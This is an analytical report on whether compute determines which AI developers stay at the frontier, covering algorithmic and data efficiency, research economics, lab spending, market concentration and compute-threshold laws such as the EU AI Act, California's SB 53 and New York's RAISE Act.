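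They then compared Transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to match a fairly weak model and a twenty-ninth to match a better one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to Transformers reduced the compute needed 352-fold, and that the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data reduced it another 3.7-fold. With smaller improvements included, the total reduction was about 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP but perhaps only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. By that calculation, someone training small models gained less from new methods over a decade than from better chips.

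If the gain rose steadily between those two points, it grew about 2.3-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, so a lab with ten times as many chips as its rival would have gained about 2.3 times as much from the same published ideas.

If it holds at today's scales, this would be strong evidence against algorithms as a substitute for compute. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues also tested whether new methods had changed how steeply performance rises with scale, and found very little effect in their data. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments isolate the cause better, but Ho and colleagues' observational data cover much larger models. Neither study provides much evidence about reinforcement learning, which has driven many of the recent gains.

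### Data

Better data can substitute for some compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han combined public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the best new data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and the best new recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

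Most of the improvement came from filtering. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to choose text that helps a model learn.

Filtering may help small labs more than large ones, because a large model can absorb much more useless text than a small one. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a lab training a very large model would have to reuse the same text many times. Patel and Han didn't test anything near frontier scale, and their collections were public, so a lab couldn't have gained a lasting advantage from them.

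Private data might provide such an advantage. One example may be xAI, which worked with Cursor before it returned to the leading group in the summer of 2026. But private data are expensive. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have billions of dollars in data-related costs, including environments for reinforcement learning. A lab that can't afford enough chips will also struggle to outbid them for data.

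The limited supply of human text could in principle help labs with few chips. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss, a lab that runs out of new text can still reduce the model-size term by training a larger model, but the data term stops falling. The leaders' loss would then approach a minimum, and other labs with the same text would catch up.

Two papers suggest that compute can lower this floor. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies training with a fixed amount of unique text and unlimited compute. A lab can spend the extra compute on a larger model or on more passes through the text. Repetition eventually makes a model memorise its training data, so the lab also needs stronger regularisation, which constrains training to discourage memorising. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) adds ensembles. A lab trains several models on the same text, combines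 their predictions and then distils the group into a single model that takes less compute to run. Training five models of the same size takes about five times the compute of training one, so a lab that uses these methods to make up for a shortage of data needs more chips.

Synthetic data, which models write, also take compute to produce. By the counting rule behind 6ND, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to write a token and 6N to train on it. If a lab keeps one attempt in 64 because the others fail, each token it keeps takes 128N operations to produce, about 21 times as many as training on it. A stronger model fails less often, which again helps the leaders. A lab with few chips can avoid most of this computation by distilling someone else's model, but then it depends on that model.

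A shortage of data could still slow the leading labs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow progress but not prevent it from accelerating. If they slow progress more than the paper predicts, labs with less compute will have more time to catch up.

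### Researchers and experiments

How far talent can replace compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and labs respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, a lab can make up for any shortage of compute with enough extra research labour. When it is below 1, extra labour helps only up to a limit, because researchers run out of chips to test their ideas.

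Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research output:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is research labour, γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity. In this example, both inputs have equal weight (γ = 0.5), and K, L and F are 1 for the leading lab. Another lab has K = 0.1.

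With σ = 2, the formula becomes F = (0.5√K + 0.5√L)². To match the leader's research output (F = 1), the lab needs √L = 2 − √0.1 ≈ 1.68, so L ≈ 2.8, or about 2.8 times the leader's labour.

With σ = 0.5, the formula becomes F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). When K = 0.1, the first term in the bracket is 5, so F can't exceed 0.2 even with infinitely many researchers.

| Elasticity | Output with a tenth of the compute and the same labour | Labour needed to match the leader |
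|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 2.8 times as much |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 18% | No amount is enough |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. When they measured it in operations, the elasticity was 2.58, because operations had become much cheaper relative to wages and the labs had increased their compute per employee even faster.

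Their second version counts how many experiments a lab can run at nearly the scale of its current models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing operations got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

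The second version seems closer to how labs work, since an idea that succeeds in a small model may fail in a large one. In a remark quoted by Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says this is true of many innovations. But the data behind this version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on research, experiments and unreleased models as on final training runs. If the ratio changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

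Even with an elasticity of 2, the new start-ups would struggle to make up for their lack of compute with talent. Safe Superintelligence could have rented about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute with all the money it had raised by the end of 2025. To match OpenAI, it would then need 2.8 times as much research labour, and it would have no money left to pay for it. A few exceptional researchers may be worth many ordinary ones, which the formula ignores, but OpenAI and its main rivals employ exceptional researchers too. Frontier labs are also hiring quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that their total staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

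### How much compute past innovations took

Important algorithmic ideas have often taken little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. About half could have been developed on eight H100s. A quarter took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing some of them required many chips at once. The Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

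These figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work and later tests at larger scale. They also cover only methods that open developers described, so they miss expensive discoveries inside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI's research spending suggests these omissions are large. But researchers with plenty of compute may have used more than they needed.

Barnett found that the compute used per innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost none. If that continued, a typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, about 30% of V3's pretraining compute. Every lab in the comparison table could run at least a few such experiments. The compute for the largest training runs has grown faster, at 4.4-fold a year, so an innovation takes less and less compute relative to a frontier model.

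Together, the work of Barnett and of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that a good idea can take little compute to find but be far more valuable to a lab with many chips. The Transformer took eight chips to invent, and its advantage over older designs grew as labs built larger models. A small lab may therefore discover the next major method, but a larger lab may benefit most from it unless the small lab can keep the method secret while it raises money for compute.

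### AI systems as researchers

AI now does part of the research. METR spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

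Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that rivals could copy some of its methods and that secrecy helps it stay ahead.

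Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. One commenter discussing an analysis by Kwa says their team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each additional point on Epoch AI's index would need to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising. If it passed 15%, the first lab to build a good enough AI researcher could in theory pull away from rivals that have more compute.

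That lab would still need chips, because AI systems that do research run on them. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research labour is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that a lab's inference compute can run. A lab with a tenth of the chips can run a tenth of the experiments, and as AI does more of the work, its research labour also falls closer to a tenth. With a tenth of both inputs, the formula gives a tenth of the output, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. Hiring more people can partly make up for a shortage of compute when people do all the research, but it helps much less when they are a small part of the workforce.

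The shortage of experiments could also get worse. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour might replace human labour, but does not account for how a lack of compute for experiments or training could slow progress. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, a large supply of AI researchers will mostly produce more ideas than the available chips can test. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic has one of the largest supplies of compute in the world.

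Smaller labs can get some of the same research help by renting the leaders' AI models or running open-weight ones. They get it later, because the leaders use their newest models internally before releasing them. They also pay for every hour of work, and a leader short of capacity can limit how much it sells.

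## How many developers can compete, and who can oversee them

If a lab needs roughly as much compute as its rivals to stay at the frontier, the number of competitors depends on how many companies can pay the leaders' compute bill every year. At late-2026 prices, about seven can. Many more can afford to follow some months behind, and laws written with the leaders in mind can fail to cover them.

### What it costs to compete

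Grok 4's training run is the most expensive known, at an estimated $490 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, so it has roughly doubled each year. In 2024 Epoch AI expected faster growth, which would have taken the most expensive runs past $1 billion by 2027. Growth may not have slowed, though, because the leading labs haven't said what their 2026 models cost to train.

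A year of research compute costs far more than one training run. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The split that Downing reports implies that it spent at least $5.9 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its compute. If two-thirds of that went to research, it was spending on research at an annual rate of about $27 billion. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 would put $25 billion toward research if the company again uses half its compute for that purpose.

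These bills are also growing faster than the cost of a single run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts OpenAI's growth at 3x per year. At those two rates, research spending of $25 billion in 2026 would reach $75–100 billion in 2027 if research keeps its share of compute spending.

| Goal | Approximate cost of compute | Developers that could pay |
|---|---|---|
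| Follow at a distance, as Z.ai and MiniMax did in 2025 | $0.14–0.22 billion a year | Dozens |
| Train one model on the scale of Grok 4 | $0.5 billion | Perhaps 15–20 |
| Match the research compute of OpenAI or Anthropic in late 2026 | $25 billion a year | About seven |

The last column is a rough judgement based on the companies' known income and funding. The seven are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba comes close, with planned investment of about $18 billion a year, but that has to cover all its AI work. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would pay for several runs like Grok 4's, but only about six weeks of the leaders' research compute.

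Most of the seven can draw on other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have to earn or raise the money. Their combined revenue reached an annual rate of $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of that, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is less than half of what one frontier leader spends on research.

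Even the leading companies are financially stretched. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. Research alone would use that up in about a year and a half if spending started at $27 billion a year and quadrupled annually. Anthropic won't have to rely on savings, since its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). But its commitments up to the end of 2030 total about $448 billion (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*), which is more than $100 billion a year. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

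The supply of chips also limits how many labs can compete. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 9% of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had ever sold. That supply was enough for at most 11 labs of that size, and only if nobody used the chips for anything else. The five largest labs together used about 31%. They can grow faster than the world's chip supply for a few years by outbidding other users, but their share can only about triple before they are using all of it.

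### Will a few companies take the whole market?

The economic case for expecting concentration is that research costs the same however many customers a lab has. A lab with $100 billion of revenue can spend $25 billion on research compute and keep three-quarters of its revenue, while a lab with $10 billion can't match that spending without losing money. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models therefore tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. It calls on competition authorities to keep the market open to newcomers and to stop a dominant developer from extending its power into the products that others build on its models.

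Customers' data could strengthen this tendency. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a loop in which usage produces data, data improve the model and a better model attracts more usage. The outcome depends on the ratio of how much each round of usage improves the model to how quickly old data lose value. Several companies can coexist if the ratio is below a critical value, but the leader pulls away if it is above. The paper suggests that the shift from public text to human feedback and synthetic data has pushed the industry towards the latter outcome, and it supports making companies share data.

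This is a theoretical result, and so far the leaders' revenues don't fit it well. OpenAI started with far more customers than Anthropic, yet Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion. But Anthropic was already one of the five labs with the most compute, so its overtaking OpenAI is weak evidence of how a newcomer would fare.

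The main argument against concentration is that developers with much less compute can imitate the leaders. Denain and Wu report that Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to mid-2025, about 4% of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Its GLM-4.6 model, released in September 2025, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had seven months earlier. MiniMax spent less, $141 million in a year. But Denain and Wu note that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. A company that depends on copying the leaders can lower the price of last year's capabilities, but it doesn't threaten their lead in the newest ones.

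Renting computing power lowers the upfront cost of entry. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI, while a lab that rents can spread the expense over years. Renting doesn't make the yearly bill much smaller, though. Even a successful lab can also depend on its rivals for sales as well as chips. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan.

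*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a few companies may hold a large share of a market because they are more efficient, not because they face little competition. How concentrated the market looks also depends on how one defines it. For routine coding, buyers can choose from dozens of models, including free open-weight ones, so no seller can charge much. Buyers have far fewer options for long and difficult tasks. The developers who sell models for those tasks probably have most of the power to set prices, but only until others catch up.

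### Why laws count operations

A regulator that wants to catch risky models before release needs something it can measure early. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until its developer has trained and tested it, but a developer can calculate training compute from its plans. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, whereas a stolen algorithm fits on a memory stick. Chips are also easy to count, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

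*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that scaling laws let regulators roughly predict how capable the next model will be. A high threshold also means that few small developers would have to comply, because models above it cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute only as a first filter. They consider it the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, but think tests of those models should then determine what their developers must do.

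Three laws show how legislators have applied this idea:

| Law | Which developers it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect it from theft | Duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Those with a model above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish safety information and, for the larger companies, a safety framework; report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
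| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP, using a similar revenue test | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or nearly $2 billion for a company with $65 billion in revenue. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

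In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counted three states with laws requiring safety frameworks. Congress was considering several proposals, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published their own. ARI objects that no American law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks, so a company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. ARI also says the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified, so federal officials already have a good deal of influence without any threshold.

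### How many models will cross the line

More models exceed a fixed threshold every year as compute gets cheaper and budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how quickly the number will rise. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training released models. They then divided that compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023 and counted the models above a given threshold. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

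| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within tenfold of the largest run so far, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The last row stays flat because a relative threshold rises with the largest run. In a typical version of their model, the largest run of the year takes about 16% of all the compute that goes into released models. Models at least a tenth of its size, including the largest itself, take about 90%, and their average size is about 0.39 times that of the largest. The number of such models is then

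0.9 / (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14

Total compute doesn't appear in the formula, so the number stays the same as the industry grows.

If each of the largest runs takes 16% of the available compute, at most six developers can complete one in the same year. Kumar and Manning considered shares from 5%, which would allow 20 developers, to 50%, which would allow two. They expected more companies to carry out the largest runs over time, but the growth in research budgets since then suggests that fewer will.

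The forecast is hard to check against 2026 because most leading labs don't disclose how much compute they used. Kumar and Manning knew of two models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025, and Grok 4 followed in July. Three by the end of that year would be at the very bottom of their range. In 2026, OpenAI's base model for GPT-5.6 Sol probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, if Microsoft's claim about it is right, and Microsoft's own MAI-Base-2 may have too. That makes four or five identifiable models, compared with a forecast of 24, though the true number is almost certainly higher than five.

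Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecast around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The conservative scenario assumes that companies finish the data centres they are already building and then stop increasing investment. Spending didn't level off in 2026, but much of the new compute may have gone to research, reinforcement learning and serving customers rather than to additional large training runs. In that case, both forecasts could be too high even though the industry grew as fast as they assumed.

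Neither forecast gives the number of models a regulator would have to examine. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because they share a training run, while a law might treat them as two. The EU also has no authority over a model that a developer trains and releases only in China.

### Objections to compute thresholds

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Recent models give her some support. Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts GPT-5 below the California and New York thresholds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an equally capable model, is just below the EU threshold, although any training that the estimate leaves out could push it over. Mistral Large 2, a much weaker model from 2024, is at twice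 the EU threshold.

Heim and Koessler respond that a compute threshold can work as a filter even if it makes some mistakes. If it catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is a bigger problem, but a law can include a way to correct that mistake. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as models above the threshold, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. This makes the EU's threshold flexible, as long as the Commission has staff who can test models quickly.

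As training methods become more efficient, a single compute threshold cannot both cover every dangerous model and single out the leaders. If methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, a developer in 2026 needs only about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to match what took 10^25 FLOP in 2023. A threshold meant to catch every model above a given level of danger would therefore have to fall about 20-fold in three years, and it would soon apply to hundreds of models. A threshold meant to catch only the leaders would have to rise with the largest training run.

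Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a promising alternative because it accounts for better methods. But estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 2.8-fold to 60-fold, so a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Inference can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens regulation based on training-compute thresholds, because a model below the threshold might match one above it if its user pays for enough computation. A threshold that included inference would depend on how people use the model, which a regulator can't know before release. The paper adds that someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to make good use of most of it. Large amounts of inference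 also need many chips, so a regulator that watches data centres could still find the heaviest users.

Two models trained with equal compute can also differ greatly in capability because, as Epoch AI points out, reasoning training probably yields more per operation than extra pretraining does. Distillation can also keep a strong model below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, so someone could make an open-weight model more dangerous with little compute. Laws can cover some of these cases. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Such a rule is difficult to enforce when the developer is abroad and denies copying anything.

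### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws apply to large AI developers as companies rather than to particular models or uses. The evidence on compute supports this approach more than a threshold for single training runs. A lab's total compute was a better guide to its rank at the end of 2025 than the size of any one run, and most of OpenAI's spending went to experiments and unreleased models. A rule for companies could also cover a powerful model that a lab uses only for its own research.

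A law covering every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research compute would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, whether or not their latest models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. It would almost certainly apply to Google and Meta too. It would leave out Z.ai and MiniMax, at least on their 2025 budgets. Leaving them out is acceptable if the aim is to supervise the companies that create new capabilities, but the law would be inadequate for controlling everyone who has those capabilities.

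California and New York already combine the two approaches by adding a revenue test. But revenue is a poor measure of a research lab, and research spending would be a better test. Safe Superintelligence, which has nothing to sell yet, could train an extremely powerful model and still avoid the duties that apply only above $500 million in revenue.

Spending is harder to check than revenue because companies must decide what counts. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models using capacity that the developers may be unable to move to research. Two labs with equal research programmes could report different totals if they count this capacity differently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company allocates its compute. A law could require every large developer to publish such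 figures using common definitions, which would also let outsiders test forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold.

### If compute decides who leads

If only about seven companies can afford to stay at the frontier, supervising them is practical. Anthropic plans to admit independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its internal risk teams have. Fifty evaluators at each of seven companies would total 350 people, whereas Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees in September 2026.

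International supervision would also be easier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes national rules based on compute, which would include requiring companies to report how they use their data centres and to get approval before risky training runs. An international agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites would check that countries enforced these rules. The agency could work only if the few countries with large data centres let its inspectors in.

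The drawback of this outcome is that a handful of companies would control a very important technology. Sastry and colleagues warn that governing compute could concentrate power further. An expensive licence protects the companies that already have one, and a regulator that needs the labs' experts to understand their models may come to share the labs' views. A government could also misuse its influence over so few suppliers, for example by blocking releases for political reasons.

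Voluntary restraint has a poor record even among a small group. According to ARI, each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. Seven companies could agree to slow down more easily than 70, but competition law often forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they sell. A government would therefore probably have to order or approve the slowdown.

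### If capability spreads

If efficient methods and distillation let other developers catch up, supervising the leaders controls a new capability only until the others have it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. At that pace, open-weight models would match the hacking ability of Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model, around the end of 2026.

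The leading lab can use those months to give software companies the model, so that they can find and fix their weaknesses first. Once an equally good open-weight model is available, anyone can remove its safeguards, and no regulator can recall it. Epoch AI's polls found no detectable rise between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. That is mildly reassuring, but by these estimates the polls ended before open-weight models had caught up with Fable 5.

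A long review before release could use up some of the leader's head start. Suppose an open-weight developer is six months behind and a regulator holds back the leader's model for three months. If the follower works independently, the public has the leader's model for only three months before the open version arrives. If the follower depends on distilling that model, it also has to wait for the release, and the lead stays closer to six months. Giving defenders access during the review would avoid much of this problem in either case.

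### What this means for current proposals

If a few companies stay ahead, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP will cover dozens of models far from the frontier, and the Commission could save effort by raising it or tying it to the largest training run. If capability spreads, the Commission will have to rely more on its power to designate models below the threshold. California's and New York's laws focus on large companies, so they are better suited to the first outcome, but a developer with modest revenue and a strong open-weight model could escape their main duties.

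In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. If compute decides who leads, the compact would reach nearly every frontier developer with both the United States and China as members, but very few with neither. If both joined, the independent checks would be its most valuable part.

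If capability spreads, disclosure would matter more. Other governments could use reports from the leading labs to anticipate what open-weight models might be able to do six months or a year later, in time to prepare hospitals, banks and power companies. A promise of human oversight would be worth less, because a developer can't make strangers supervise a model that they run on their own computers. The evidence from 2026 fits a mixture of the two outcomes, with a few companies reaching new capabilities first and others following within months. In that case, the compact would need both inspections of the largest developers and a plan for when their capabilities become public.
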